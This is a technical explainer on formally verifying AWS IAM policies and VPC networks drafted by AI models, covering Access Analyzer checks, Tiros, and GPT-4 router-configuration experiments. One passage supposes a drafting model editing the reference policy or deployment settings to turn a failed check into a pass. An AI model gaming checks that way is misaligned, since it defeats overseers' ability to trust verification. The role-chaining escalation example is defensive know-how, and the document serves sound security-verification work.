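In a random sample of one million requests to IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, the median response took 182 milliseconds and 99% took no more than 349 milliseconds. The 349-millisecond figure is about twice the time within which Zelkova answered 99% of its single-policy questions in 2018. IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer saves time by reusing formulas for policies it has already translated and by dropping statements that cannot apply to the requester.

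Barnett and colleagues describe three uses within Amazon:

- A security tool looks for every principal that can reach highly sensitive data, such as payment and health records.
- Another tool checks proposed changes to SCPs. It confirms that a change doesn't permit access that should never exist and doesn't block access that applications need.
- A service that sets up resources in customers' accounts checks in advance that no policy will block its actions.

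The second use covers both kinds of error from the payroll example, excess access and missing access, across a whole organisation. A mistake in an SCP can lock out every user in a large part of a company, so checking changes to SCPs before they take effect is especially valuable.

### Gaining rights through a chain

Even a perfect model of all the policies only predicts whether a single request would succeed. An attacker can send several, and an early request can change what later ones can do.

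*Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning*, by Xu, Guo and colleagues, gives an example with three roles. R1 may take on R2's permissions, R2 may take on R3's, and R3 may attach policies to R1. Each permission could have a sensible purpose, but together they let a program running as R1 become R2, then R3, and then give R1 administrator rights. A solver could have correctly proved beforehand that R1 cannot read the payroll under the policies then in force, but the proof would stop applying once R1 used the chain to change those policies.

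The researchers' tool, Security Invariants, uses two kinds of reasoning to handle such chains. It turns a snapshot of the resources in a set of accounts into a graph, with resources as points and relationships as arrows. Where a relationship depends on an IAM policy, Zelkova determines whether the arrow exists. Apache Jena, an open-source reasoning program, then searches the graph for forbidden patterns, such as a path from R1 back to itself that ends with the right to edit R1's policies.

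The same graph can express rules that have little to do with access. For example, AWS requires production buckets to keep logs but exempts buckets that store logs, because otherwise every log bucket would need another log bucket. A checker that examines one bucket at a time cannot determine whether another bucket sends its logs to that one.

AWS runs Security Invariants in the security reviews of its own services before launch. The tool can analyse more than 600 million resources in 24 hours. The engineers who build the services must either fix each finding or explain why it isn't a risk, and they marked 7% of findings as not useful. That 7% is made up of the 5.2% of all findings where another protection already dealt with the risk, the 1.7% that concerned test resources, and the 0.1% that were mistakes by the tool. These figures measure false alarms and don't measure how many dangerous chains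 the tool misses.

The search might miss some paths because it covers only the kinds of link that someone has specified. In 2018 the security researcher Spencer Gietzen listed 21 permissions and sets of permissions that let an AWS identity gain further rights. Datadog Security Labs' *introducing pathfinding.cloud* presents a catalogue of more than 60, and researchers find new ones every year. Even if Zelkova's result is correct for every arrow in the graph, the graph omits any kind of link that nobody has discovered.

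### What customers can use

IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer and Security Invariants are internal to Amazon. Customers have a related feature in IAM Access Analyzer called internal access findings, which lists the users and roles inside an organisation that can reach a chosen resource. *AWS Partners enhance cloud security with new IAM Access Analyzer internal access*, by Patel and Ivanou, dates the feature's launch to 17 June 2025. The table compares internal access findings with the other AWS tools that customers can use to check access.

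| Tool | What it considers | When it runs | What an answer covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom policy checks | only the policies submitted | before deployment | every request |
| IAM Policy Simulator | a draft or existing policy, plus limits and a bucket policy if supplied | before deployment | one request |
| External access findings | the resource's policy and limits on the resource | usually within 30 minutes of a policy change | access from outside |
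| Internal access findings | all policies in the account or organisation | daily | access by users and roles inside |

According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the internal analysis combines policies on users and roles, policies on resources, permissions boundaries, and the organisation's limits on identities and resources. Barnett and colleagues named this kind of audit as their next step for customers. AWS attributes the feature to automated reasoning, so it probably uses the same model, but the announcement doesn't name the tool, so this is unconfirmed.

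The internal analysis has some practical limits. It covers S3 buckets and two kinds of database resource, and customers pay for each resource they monitor. It doesn't work for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles. If more than 3,000 of them can reach one resource, the customer gets an error instead of a list, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer error findings*. (An error of this kind is useful in itself, since few sensitive files need 3,000 readers.)

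External access findings treat delegation more cautiously. They don't depend on what is inside the other account, so the owner of the Photo bucket would get the same finding in cases A and C, even though Ace can read the photos only in case C. AWS's reasons are that the other account's policies are private and that the owner should know about potential access even if nobody can use it yet. The warning in case A is reasonable because an administrator in account 111 could turn case A into case C at any time without telling account 222.

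None of the tools in the table is designed to search for chains like the one from R1 back to R1. The "complex access paths" in AWS's description of internal findings are combinations of identity and resource policies, as in case C. Customers can use other products to look for chains. Xu and colleagues counted Prowler, an open-source security scanner, among the tools that could not analyse relationships between resources. Prowler's *Attack Paths* describes a later feature, added in version 5.17, that searches a graph for ways to gain rights. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Greenlight, an AWS service in preview, can find combinations of access that might let an AI agent do something unintended.

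### When a harmless draft meets a real account

Suppose a drafting model writes Ace's policy, which is meant to let Ace read the Photo bucket. The draft has no effect if account 222 has granted nothing (case B), but it lets Ace read every photo if account 222 already trusts account 111. The outcome depends on account 222's policy, which may not have been in the drafting model's input. Likewise, a one-statement draft that lets R1 take on R2's permissions would look routine, but it could complete the chain to administrator rights.

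Custom policy checks can't detect either problem by themselves. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* explains that the checks use only the information in the submitted policies. They can't determine, for example, whether an account belongs to a particular organisation.

Adding a policy to a role can only open requests that the new policy itself allows. If a solver proves that a draft policy allows nothing outside an upper limit, adding it cannot directly open anything outside that limit in any account. It could still do so indirectly, through permissions that lead to other permissions, such as taking on another role or editing policies. The limit should therefore exclude those permissions unless someone has reviewed them. This will reject some harmless drafts, because the check cannot determine which roles are safe to take on.

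The simulator can consider more context. It evaluates a new policy as if it were attached to the role, and users can add another account's bucket policy and the organisation's limits through the API. Someone who suspects that Ace can read the photos could confirm it this way before deployment, but they would have to think of testing that request and get the bucket's policy from its owner.

Internal access findings cover all the requests and policies within an organisation, but only for policies already in force, and the analysis runs once a day. A harmful draft could therefore be live for hours before anyone sees a finding. A team could first deploy the draft to a test organisation with copies of the real policies and no real data, then wait for the findings there, but this would work only as long as the copies stayed accurate. Amazon's own teams can avoid the wait when they change an SCP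 by submitting the proposed text to IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer together with the existing policies.

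## Which checks can be run on AI-drafted infrastructure code before deployment?

IAM Access Analyzer offers two kinds of check for undeployed policies. Policy validation gives advice on the policy's wording, and custom policy checks use Zelkova to prove what the policy allows. Both work on IAM policies, so another tool must first extract the policies from the Terraform or CloudFormation draft. That step can introduce errors that are easier to overlook than a failed check.

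### Advice and proofs

Policy validation checks a policy against the grammar of the IAM language and AWS's list of good practices. It returns errors, security warnings, general warnings and suggestions. For example, AWS's *Validate IAM policies in CloudFormation templates using IAM Access Analyzer* runs it on a draft that contains the action `sqs:ReceiveMessages`, and gets an error because the action is actually called `sqs:ReceiveMessage`. Another rule warns about policies that allow `iam:PassRole` on every resource. This permission lets someone hand a role to an AWS service, such as a virtual machine, which can then use the role's access.

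A language model could easily make mistakes like these, since a wrong action name can look right. A misspelled action grants nothing in an Allow statement and blocks nothing in a Deny statement. But a draft can follow every rule on the list and still let the intern read the payroll, because none of the rules cover who should read it.

Two other features of Access Analyzer can't check a new draft because they rely on past activity. One finds roles, passwords and permissions that nobody has used for a set period, 90 days by default. The other generates a policy from the actions recorded in an account's activity logs.

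### The three custom policy checks

AWS's *Checks for validating policies* describes three checks built on Zelkova. If P is the draft and R is a reference policy, each check asks whether any request can satisfy a formula. In outline, the formulas are:

```
CheckNoNewAccess:       P ∧ ¬R
CheckAccessNotGranted:  P ∧ (a is a listed action) ∧ (r is a listed resource)
CheckNoPublicAccess:    P ∧ (the request comes from the public)
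```

The result is PASS if the solver proves that no request satisfies the formula, and FAIL otherwise. The check also fails in the rare cases that Zelkova can't decide, so FAIL means only that the policy *might* allow the access. AWS describes a PASS only as "a high degree of assurance" that the policy doesn't grant the access.

For `CheckNoNewAccess`, R can be the policy's previous version. In an example from AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the old version lets users start and stop only the virtual machines tagged with their own user name. The new version allows the same two actions without that condition, so it fails the check, even though comparing the lists of actions would have found no difference.

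The reference policy R can also set an upper limit for many policies. AWS recommends writing it with one statement that allows a broad set of actions and a second that denies the forbidden access. This is easier to get right than the university's reference policy, which had to list everything the rule didn't cover. AWS's example denies `iam:PassRole` on a group of sensitive roles, so any draft that allows that action on any of those roles fails the check.

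`CheckAccessNotGranted` takes a list of actions, resources or both, and fails if the draft allows any listed action on any listed resource. It needs no reference policy. If the user lists only actions, the check covers every resource, and if the user lists only resources, it covers every action. In AWS's example, the list contains `dynamodb:DeleteTable` and the draft allows `dynamodb:Delete*`. The check fails, whereas a text search of the draft for `DeleteTable` would find nothing.

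AWS's *CheckAccessNotGranted* has no input field for conditions, so a rule such as "nobody may read these files from outside our network" still needs a reference policy. Each call also accepts only one list of actions and one list of resources. A rule against deleting files in one bucket and writing files in another needs two calls, because a single call would check for both actions in both buckets.

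`CheckNoPublicAccess` takes a resource policy and the type of resource it protects. AWS's *CheckNoPublicAccess* lists 26 types, including S3 buckets, message queues and encryption keys, and the service returns an error for any other type.

All three checks look for excess access, but `CheckNoNewAccess` can also find missing access if the user swaps its inputs, submitting a policy L with the minimum required access as the new policy and the draft P as the existing one. The check then looks for requests that L allows and P does not (L ∧ ¬P). If the program is already running, the policy that Access Analyzer generates from activity logs could be a starting point for L, though it would leave out anything the program did not do in the period the logs cover.

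According to AWS, the checks use only the submitted policies, so they can't compare access that depends on the values of `aws:PrincipalOrgId` or `aws:PrincipalAccount`, the condition keys for the requester's organisation and account. This makes them unreliable for judging an edit that replaces one organisation's identifier with another. AWS charges for each custom policy check.

### A Terraform draft from request to verdict

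Suppose an administrator asks a drafting model to let the role `report-builder` list and read the files in the `example-reports` bucket. The model writes this Terraform code:

```hcl
resource "aws_iam_role_policy" "report_builder" {
  name = "read-reports"
  role = "report-builder"

  policy = jsonencode({
    Version = "2012-10-17"
    Statement = [
      {
        Effect   = "Allow"
        Action   = "s3:ListBucket"
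        Resource = "arn:aws:s3:::example-reports"
      },
      {
        Effect   = "Allow"
        Action   = "s3:Get*"
        Resource = "arn:aws:s3:::example-*"
      }
    ]
  })
}
```

The company has a reference policy, `limit.json`, that states the most access any role for handling reports should have:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
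      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-reports"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-reports/*"
    }
  ]
}
```

AWS has an open-source tool, *IAM Policy Validator for Terraform*, that extracts the policies from Terraform code and submits them to Access Analyzer. Its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, gives the commands. The first two create a Terraform plan and convert it to JSON, and the third runs the check, all without deploying anything.

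```
terraform plan -out tf.plan
terraform show -json -no-color tf.plan > tf.json
tf-policy-validator check-no-new-access \
  --config iam_check/config/default.yaml \
  --template-path tf.json --region us-east-1 \
  --reference-policy limit.json --reference-policy-type identity
```

The check fails. In the format of *To check whether new access is allowed for an updated policy*, an example for AWS's command-line tool, the main part of Access Analyzer's response would be:

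```json
{
  "result": "FAIL",
  "reasons": [
    {
      "description": "New access in the statement with index: 1.",
      "statementIndex": 1
    }
  ]
}
```

AWS counts statements from zero, so index 1 is the second statement. It has two faults. The pattern `example-*` covers every bucket whose name starts with `example-`, and `s3:Get*` covers many operations besides reading a file. The response identifies the statement but doesn't separate the two faults or give a request that breaks the limit. Someone who fixes only the bucket name will therefore get the same response again. The table shows the second statement in each version of the draft, with a request that breaks the limit. (These requests are not part of the response.)

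| Version | Action | Resource | Request outside the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `s3:Get*` | `example-*` | read `example-payroll/march.csv` | FAIL |
| 2 | `s3:Get*` | `example-reports/*` | read the access list of `q3.pdf` | FAIL |
| 3 | `s3:GetObject` | `example-reports/*` | none | PASS |

The third version of the statement is:

```hcl
{
  Effect   = "Allow"
  Action   = "s3:GetObject"
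  Resource = "arn:aws:s3:::example-reports/*"
}
```

The PASS covers only the upper limit. A draft that let the role list the files but not read them would also pass, so the administrator should run the check again with the inputs swapped and a lower limit that contains both permissions.

If a policy has several faulty statements, the service reports only one at a time, so AWS advises fixing that statement and rerunning the check until the policy passes. Teams usually automate the checks. In AWS's walkthrough, they run whenever a developer proposes a change, and a failure appears as a comment on the proposal. The validator also exits with an error code when a check fails, which stops an automated deployment.

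Anyone who can edit the reference policy can turn a failure into a pass. The validator also has options to skip chosen resource types and to let a deployment continue despite a failure. The drafting model should therefore not be able to change the reference policy or the deployment settings, even if it can edit other files in the same project.

### What the extraction can miss

The draft above contains the bucket's name, so Terraform can work out the whole policy in advance. If the draft also created the bucket, the model might refer to it as `aws_s3_bucket.reports.arn`, a value that may not be available until the bucket exists. According to a reply in bullpup597's HashiCorp forum thread *New S3 bucket and policy*, Terraform treats the policy as a single string, so if any part of it is unknown, the plan shows the whole policy as "known after apply".

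The validator then has no policy to check. PyPI gives an example of this for version 0.0.6, where the tool reports that it found no IAM policy. The tool also exits with a success code when it has no findings, so a team that looks only at the exit code could deploy a policy that no solver has checked. Homebrew's *terraform-iam-policy-validator* lists 0.0.9 as the current version, but any tool that reads only the plan will have the same problem.

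Access Analyzer fails any policy its solver can't decide, but a policy that can't be read during extraction may get through unchecked. A team can avoid some of these cases by building the ARN from a bucket name already fixed in the file. It could also block any draft if fewer policies were checked than the Terraform code contains.

When a CloudFormation template refers to a new resource, AWS's validator replaces the reference with an ARN of the right form, taking the account from the user's credentials and the region from the command. If it can't work out the resource's name, it makes one up. PyPI's *IAM Policy Validator for AWS CloudFormation* justifies this by saying that the ARN's structure matters, not the name.

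A made-up bucket name is reasonable for policy validation and for checking whether outsiders have access, but a comparison with a reference policy can depend on the real name. If the reference policy allows access only to `example-reports/*` and the tool makes up another name for the bucket, a correct draft will fail. It is more dangerous when a bad draft passes. If the reference policy denies access to buckets whose names start with `example-payroll`, a made-up name won't match, and a draft that opens the payroll bucket could pass.

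A template can also have parameters, whose values the user supplies at deployment. The check applies to the deployed policy only if the user supplies the same values for the check and the deployment, so AWS recommends using one settings file for both. For values kept in AWS's parameter store, the validator requires a version number by default, so that the value it checks is the one deployed. Some conditions in a template may still behave differently at deployment because they depend on values that don't exist when the check runs.

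Some policies don't reach the solver because the validator doesn't support them. PyPI lists ten types of resource policy that the CloudFormation tool can extract. Policies on database tables are not among them, although `CheckNoPublicAccess` can analyse those. The CloudFormation tool also can't process templates that use macros or module references. Coverage has been growing. Version 0.0.9 of the Terraform tool added nine resource types to its public access check, according to AWS Labs' *terraform-iam-policy-validator*.

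### Checking the whole template

Besides access policies, a template may determine whether a bucket keeps logs or encrypts its files. Researchers from the University of Gothenburg and AWS translated complete CloudFormation templates into description logic, a family of logics for stating facts about things and their relationships (Cauli, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Pre-Deployment Security Assessment for Cloud Services through Semantic Reasoning*). They could then check whether a planned system had a given security property. Their tool found many violations of well-known security practices in publicly available templates.

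The tool CloudFORMAL returns TRUE, FALSE or UNKNOWN for each property, according to its entry in ProVerB, a catalogue of verification tools. UNKNOWN suits templates well because description logic doesn't treat a missing fact as false. If a template leaves a bucket's encryption to be decided later, the result can be UNKNOWN. A tool that treated the missing setting as "no encryption" would raise a false alarm, and one that assumed a safe default could miss a real problem.

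When a check returns UNKNOWN, someone still has to decide what to do. Security Invariants, the Amazon tool that Xu and colleagues describe, avoids much of this uncertainty by analysing a snapshot of existing resources, but it can only find a problem after someone has created them.

### Findings on deployed resources

A deployed system can also stop matching its template. For example, someone may fix an urgent problem by editing a bucket's policy in the AWS console without updating the template that passed every check. Access Analyzer can reveal such changes because it analyzes the policies in force.

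The owner doesn't have to write a rule to get these findings. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (Backes, Berrueco and colleagues) describes the method behind them, which answers "who has access?" instead of "is this policy correct?". The owner reads a short list of answers and decides whether each one is intended.

The researchers' example has three statements. One allows requests from the private networks `vpc-a` and `vpc-b`, and another allows requests from the organisation `o-2`. The third denies requests from `vpc-b` unless they come from the organisation `o-1`. Together they have this effect:

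| Network | `o-1` | `o-2` | any other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `vpc-a` | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| `vpc-b` | allowed | denied | denied |
| any other network | denied | allowed | denied |

Listing the allowed cells would give five findings. Stratified abstraction needs only three: access from `vpc-a`, access by `o-2`, and access from `vpc-b` by `o-1`. It reaches them by starting with the broadest description and narrowing it only where necessary:

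1. The algorithm starts with "anyone". It asks Zelkova whether the policy allows a request from an unlisted network by an unlisted organisation. The answer is no, so "anyone" is too broad.
2. It then tries four descriptions that each fix one value. It keeps "`vpc-a`, any organisation", because the policy allows even unlisted organisations from there. It keeps "`o-2`, any network", because `o-2` has access even from unlisted networks. It rejects the descriptions that fix only `vpc-b` or only `o-1`.
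3. The one remaining combination not covered by a finding is `vpc-b` with `o-1`. The policy allows it, so it becomes the third finding.

This takes six Zelkova queries. The findings are sound, meaning they cover every request the policy allows, so if the owner considers each finding safe, the whole policy is safe. They can also cover requests that the policy denies. For example, the finding for `o-2` includes its requests from `vpc-b`, which the third statement blocks.

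Backes and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,387 policies in use. They set aside the 1,222 that had fewer than ten possible findings. For all but one of the other 165, the algorithm took less than 430 milliseconds per finding. For 64% of them, it produced at most a fifth of the possible findings. This is good evidence that the lists are short and quick to produce, but the researchers didn't measure whether owners who read them notice more mistakes.

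An owner can archive a finding to mark the access as intended. If someone later changes the outsider's permissions in the policy, or the conditions attached to them, Access Analyzer creates a new finding. The archived findings become a record of the access the owner accepts, provided the owner reads each one before archiving it.

In its analysis, AWS considers only conditions that outsiders can't directly influence or that otherwise matter for authorisation. A condition on the easily forged link detail from the earlier bucket example should therefore not hide a finding. As with the custom policy checks, the service reports a finding when it can't determine whether an outsider has access.

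Access previews produce the same kind of findings before deployment. The CloudFormation validator requests one for each resource policy of a supported type. Unlike `CheckNoPublicAccess`, a preview reflects the account's settings, so the two can give different results for the same draft. If the account blocks public access to its buckets, a public bucket policy fails `CheckNoPublicAccess` but produces no finding in the preview. The failure is still useful because the policy would make the bucket public if someone later turned that setting off.

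### A check that also blocks the change

Most of these checks can only warn, unless a team builds them into its deployment process. S3 Block Public Access enforces its result. AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* describes four settings, two of which deal with access lists, a separate way to share files. The other two deal with policies:

- `BlockPublicPolicy` makes S3 reject a new bucket policy if it would allow public access. It has no effect on policies already in place.
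- `RestrictPublicBuckets` limits a bucket that already has a public policy to AWS services and authorised users in the owner's account.

A new policy is treated the same whether it comes from Terraform, a drafting model or someone working in the console. The payroll draft would be rejected at deployment even if nobody had run a check, and so would a manual edit made a year later.

AWS recommends turning on `BlockPublicPolicy` for the whole account. If it is on for only one bucket, a draft policy for that bucket could let users turn it off. With the account setting on, S3 still rejects public policies even if users turn off the bucket's setting.

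`RestrictPublicBuckets` can also block access that the owner wants to keep. Suppose one statement in a bucket policy shares files with a partner's account and another opens them to everyone. S3 treats the whole policy as public, so the partner also loses access until the owner removes the public statement. The setting doesn't rewrite the policy, so turning it off while the public statement remains makes the bucket public again.

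In rare cases, Block Public Access and Access Analyzer give different results on whether a bucket is public. If a policy gives everyone permission for an action that S3 doesn't support, Block Public Access treats the bucket as public, because S3 might support the action in the future.

Block Public Access covers only public access granted through policies and access lists attached to S3 resources. It would not have stopped the first version of the `report-builder` draft, which was attached to a role and gave that role access to too many of the company's own buckets.

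## How can an AI-drafted network be checked for unwanted paths?

The network configuration controls who can connect to a database on a rented machine, while IAM policies govern requests to AWS services. A drafting model writes this configuration in the same Terraform or CloudFormation files as the policies. Reachability analysis uses the configuration to determine whether traffic can get from one point to another. AWS does this with solvers, so one analysis can cover every possible packet.

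### What decides whether traffic arrives

A Virtual Private Cloud (VPC) is a customer's own network inside AWS. It has a range of private addresses, such as `10.0.0.0/16`, which the owner divides into subnets. Traffic travels in packets, and each packet has a header with a protocol, a source address and port, and a destination address and port. Four kinds of component do most of the work of stopping a packet from the internet or letting it through:

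- The *internet gateway* connects the VPC to the internet and translates between a machine's public and private addresses. It can't deliver packets to a machine that has no public address.
- A *route table* sets where packets leaving a subnet go next, depending on their destination.
- A *subnet access list*, which AWS calls a network ACL, has numbered rules that allow or deny packets entering or leaving the subnet. The lowest-numbered rule that matches decides.
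- A *security group* is a firewall around a machine's network connection. It has only Allow rules and refuses anything that none of them matches.

A path exists only if every component on it accepts the packet. For most connections, the reply must also get back, so the route table needs a route to the sender. Security groups track open connections and let replies out automatically, but subnet access lists don't, so they need a rule that allows the reply.

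### From a network to a formula

*Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (Backes, Bayless and colleagues, 2019) describes Tiros, AWS's tool for checking networks for unwanted paths. Tiros builds a formula from three parts: a specification of how each kind of AWS component behaves, a snapshot of one customer's network, and a query that states what to look for.

In the version for SMT solvers, the network is a graph. The components are its points, and an arrow joins two components if a packet might pass from one to the other. The packet is a set of unknown bits: 8 for the protocol, 32 for each address and 16 for each port. That makes 104 bits, or about 2 × 10³¹ possible headers. Each component adds conditions that close an arrow for some packets. For a machine with the address `10.0.0.5`, two of them are:

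```
(source ≠ 10.0.0.5)       ⇒  ¬ arrow(interface → subnet)
(destination ≠ 10.0.0.5)  ⇒  ¬ arrow(subnet → interface)
```

To check whether anyone on the internet can reach a machine over SSH, Tiros sets the protocol to TCP and the destination port to 22. The solver then searches for a packet for which open arrows form a chain from the internet to a machine. If it finds one, the packet and chain are a counterexample to the claim that nobody outside can reach a machine over SSH.

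Tiros also had a version in Datalog, a language of facts and rules, that described AWS networking in more than 240 rules. Datalog handles chains of connections well. Under one rule, if machine A can open an SSH tunnel to B, and B can open one to C, then A can open one to C. An attacker can use such a chain even when no single packet could travel from A to C.

The researchers compared solvers on 10,000 network snapshots from December 2018. MonoSAT, an SMT solver that can reason about graphs, took a median of 1.39 seconds, and the Datalog solver Soufflé took 5.1. They left out a third tool, the theorem prover Vampire, because it was too slow. On artificial networks, MonoSAT could usually list the open paths among 100,000 machines, while Soufflé never could. But on one network of 10,000 machines, MonoSAT took almost an hour and Soufflé took 81 seconds, because the network had a vast number of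 separate paths and MonoSAT needed a new solver call for each. This matters less to someone who only wants to know whether any path exists.

### A database port open to the internet

Suppose an administrator asks a drafting model for a database that the company's web servers can use. The VPC has the range `10.0.0.0/16`, and the web servers are in the subnet `10.0.0.0/24`. The model puts the database at `10.0.1.15`, in a second subnet, and writes this security group:

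```yaml
DatabaseAccess:
  Type: AWS::EC2::SecurityGroup
  Properties:
    GroupDescription: PostgreSQL for the web servers
    VpcId: !Ref AppVpc
    SecurityGroupIngress:
      - IpProtocol: tcp
        FromPort: 5432
        ToPort: 5432
        CidrIp: 0.0.0.0/0
```

Port 5432 is the usual port for PostgreSQL, a database program. The draft also gives the database the public address `198.51.100.20` and gives its subnet a route to the internet, perhaps so the machine can download updates. The table traces a packet that a stranger sends from port 40000 at `192.0.2.77`.

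| Step | Component | Reason the packet passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internet gateway | `198.51.100.20` belongs to the database, so the gateway changes the destination to `10.0.1.15` |
| 2 | Subnet access list, inbound | rule 100 allows all traffic |
| 3 | Security group, inbound | TCP, port 5432, source in `0.0.0.0/0` |
| 4 | Security group, reply | the reply belongs to an open connection |
| 5 | Subnet access list, outbound | rule 100 allows all traffic, including replies to port 40000 |
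| 6 | Route table | `0.0.0.0/0` leads to the internet gateway |

Two conditions on the source address matter here. The query requires an address on the public internet, which can't be in the private range `10.0.0.0/8`. (A full query would exclude the other private ranges as well.) The security group has its own condition, which uses the same bit masks as Zelkova's formulas for network addresses:

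```
query:           (source & 0xFF000000) ≠ 0x0A000000
security group:  (source & 0x00000000) = 0x00000000
```

The mask in the second line turns every bit to zero, so the condition is true for any source, and `192.0.2.77` satisfies both lines. Now the administrator changes `CidrIp` to `10.0.0.0/24`:

```
query:           (source & 0xFF000000) ≠ 0x0A000000
security group:  (source & 0xFFFFFF00) = 0x0A000000
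```

The second line now requires the address to begin with 10.0.0, but the first line forbids it to begin with 10. No address can satisfy both, so the formula for a path is unsatisfiable. A second query, with a web server as the source, should still find a path, because the web servers' access is required.

Removing the route to the internet would also make the original formula unsatisfiable, since the reply couldn't leave. The rule for `0.0.0.0/0` would then be harmless until someone put the route back. A pattern scanner that reads only the security group would flag the rule with or without the route. It could also miss a draft with separate rules for `0.0.0.0/1` and `128.0.0.0/1`, which together admit every address, while a solver would find a path through either rule.

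### Asking about one path

Customers can put such questions to VPC Reachability Analyzer, which AWS has offered since December 2020. The user names a source and a destination, here an internet gateway and the database machine:

```
aws ec2 create-network-insights-path \
  --source igw-0a1b2c3d --destination i-0d4e5f6a \
  --protocol tcp --destination-port 5432

aws ec2 start-network-insights-analysis \
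  --network-insights-path-id nip-0b7c8d9e
```

If there is a path, the service lists every component along it. If there are several, it shows the shortest. Bayless, Backes and colleagues state in *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths* that Tiros, which powers the service, always finds a path if one exists, as long as the network uses only features that Tiros models. For such networks, a "no path" result proves that no path exists, and the check is sound in the sense used for Zelkova.

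A user can also exclude a component from the analysis. AWS's *Amazon VPC Reachability Analyzer now supports resource exclusion* (2025) suggests excluding the company's firewall. Any path that the analyzer still finds from the internet bypasses the firewall.

When a required path is missing, the service tries to show a *blocked path*, which is a complete route to the destination marked with the settings that would have to change to open it. The solver looks for the smallest set of settings it can drop from the formula to make the formula satisfiable. Bayless and colleagues tested this on 1,000 real queries that had no path. The method gave a complete blocked path for 63% of them, and 97% of those paths needed at most three changes. Most of the queries with no result involved networks that were not connected to each other.

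The smallest change isn't always the right one. In one of the researchers' examples, a machine without a public address needs to send traffic to the internet. The shorter blocked path requires a public address and a wider security group. The other requires only a new route through a NAT gateway, which lets private machines open connections to the internet without accepting connections from it. A drafting model that applied the first suggestion could make the machine more exposed than the administrator intended.

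### Searching for paths nobody has thought of

Reachability Analyzer is less useful if the administrator doesn't suspect the database. A drafting model can create machines and routes that weren't in the request, so the administrator may not think to check the dangerous pair of endpoints. Network Access Analyzer, which AWS says uses the same automated reasoning technology, searches for all paths of a given kind.

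The user describes the paths in a *Network Access Scope*, which contains conditions that a path must match and, optionally, exceptions, according to AWS's *Network Access Scopes in Network Access Analyzer*. An example in AWS's *What is Network Access Analyzer?* matches every path from an internet gateway to a network interface, except those that end at the web servers. The drafted database would appear in the findings even though the scope doesn't name it.

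The table compares the two services, using AWS's *Reachability Analyzer* guide and AWS's *How Network Access Analyzer works* (2026).

| | Reachability Analyzer | Network Access Analyzer |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can this source reach this destination? | Which paths fit this description? |
| TCP replies | analysed, except across transit gateways (hubs that join VPCs) | not analysed |
| Rules in AWS Network Firewall | rules on addresses, ports and protocols | ignored |
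| Accounts | several in one organisation | one |
| Address types | IPv4 only | IPv4 only |

Neither service sends packets. Both study the configuration, so they can't detect a crashed server or a faulty connection.

Some of the limits only cause false alarms. Network Access Analyzer may report a path that a firewall rule blocks, or one on which the reply can't return. Other limits can hide a real path. If a draft opens port 5432 to `::/0` (every IPv6 address), neither service will report it, though a simple pattern scanner would. Network Access Analyzer also leaves out paths through several AWS products, including API Gateway and Global Accelerator, and through machines that customers set up to forward traffic. A team could use a scanner to reject the features the solver doesn't model, and the solver to check the rest.

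Network Access Analyzer also isn't guaranteed to return every finding. It makes a "best effort" to return a varied and representative set, and a second run on the same network may return different findings. After fixing one path, the administrator should run the analysis again.

### Checking a draft in time

Both services work only on resources that already exist in an account, so they can't check a template. The usual solution is to deploy the draft to a test environment first. Janicas's *Integrating Network Connectivity Testing with Infrastructure Deployment* presents an AWS tool that automates this. A deployment pipeline builds a test copy of the network, runs Reachability Analyzer on a list of paths, and can stop before production if any result is wrong. Each path analysis costs $0.10.

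The sample network's list has eight paths, of which four should be open and four closed, so the test checks for both missing and excess access. The list specifies that people on the internet should be able to connect to a remote desktop server, but the server shouldn't be able to open connections to the internet. The server can still reply to people who connect because the security group lets replies out without allowing new outbound connections.

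In this tool the list of paths is part of the template, so a team should move it somewhere the drafting model can't edit it, as with a reference policy. The test copy must also match production, including any connections to partners' networks.

The services require a network to be deployed first because of how they take their input. The logic doesn't require this, since Tiros needs only a description of a network. The hedge fund Bridgewater Associates worked with AWS to build a tool on Tiros that checks new designs before deployment. According to Backes and colleagues, the tool proves that a design contains no path through which an attacker could take data out.

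### When a verifier corrects the model

Researchers have mostly tested language models on configurations for conventional routers, and none of the experiments below uses AWS networks. Researchers often use Batfish, an open-source tool that predicts how a network will behave from its router configuration files, so it can check a draft before anyone deploys it.

Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 two tasks in the first of these experiments, reported in *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* One was to translate a configuration from one manufacturer's language to another's. The drafts had serious errors, so the researchers turned the findings of Batfish and a comparison tool into plain-English corrections. After about 20 automatic corrections and two from a person, the tools found no more errors.

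The second task was to stop a network of seven routers from carrying traffic between two internet providers. It took 12 automatic corrections and two human ones. The researchers told GPT-4 to make the central router tag each incoming route with the provider it came from, and drop any route with another provider's tag before passing routes on to a provider. GPT-4 put the other providers' tags in a single rule, which blocked only routes that had all of them. Batfish found a route with just one tag that got through, but GPT-4 still couldn't fix the rule. A person had to tell it to write a separate rule for each tag.

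These counts exclude the human work of turning the goal for the whole network into rules for each router. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the overall goal and returned a packet that violated it, the model switched back and forth between wrong strategies. It did better when they gave it the rules for each router.

In *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*, the same group (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 write one filtering rule at a time for three routers. Each rule passed verification at the first attempt. But a user still had to answer 17 questions while building 14 lists of rules, because the request didn't make clear where in the list a new rule belonged. The user also had to check the formal specification, which GPT-4 had written.

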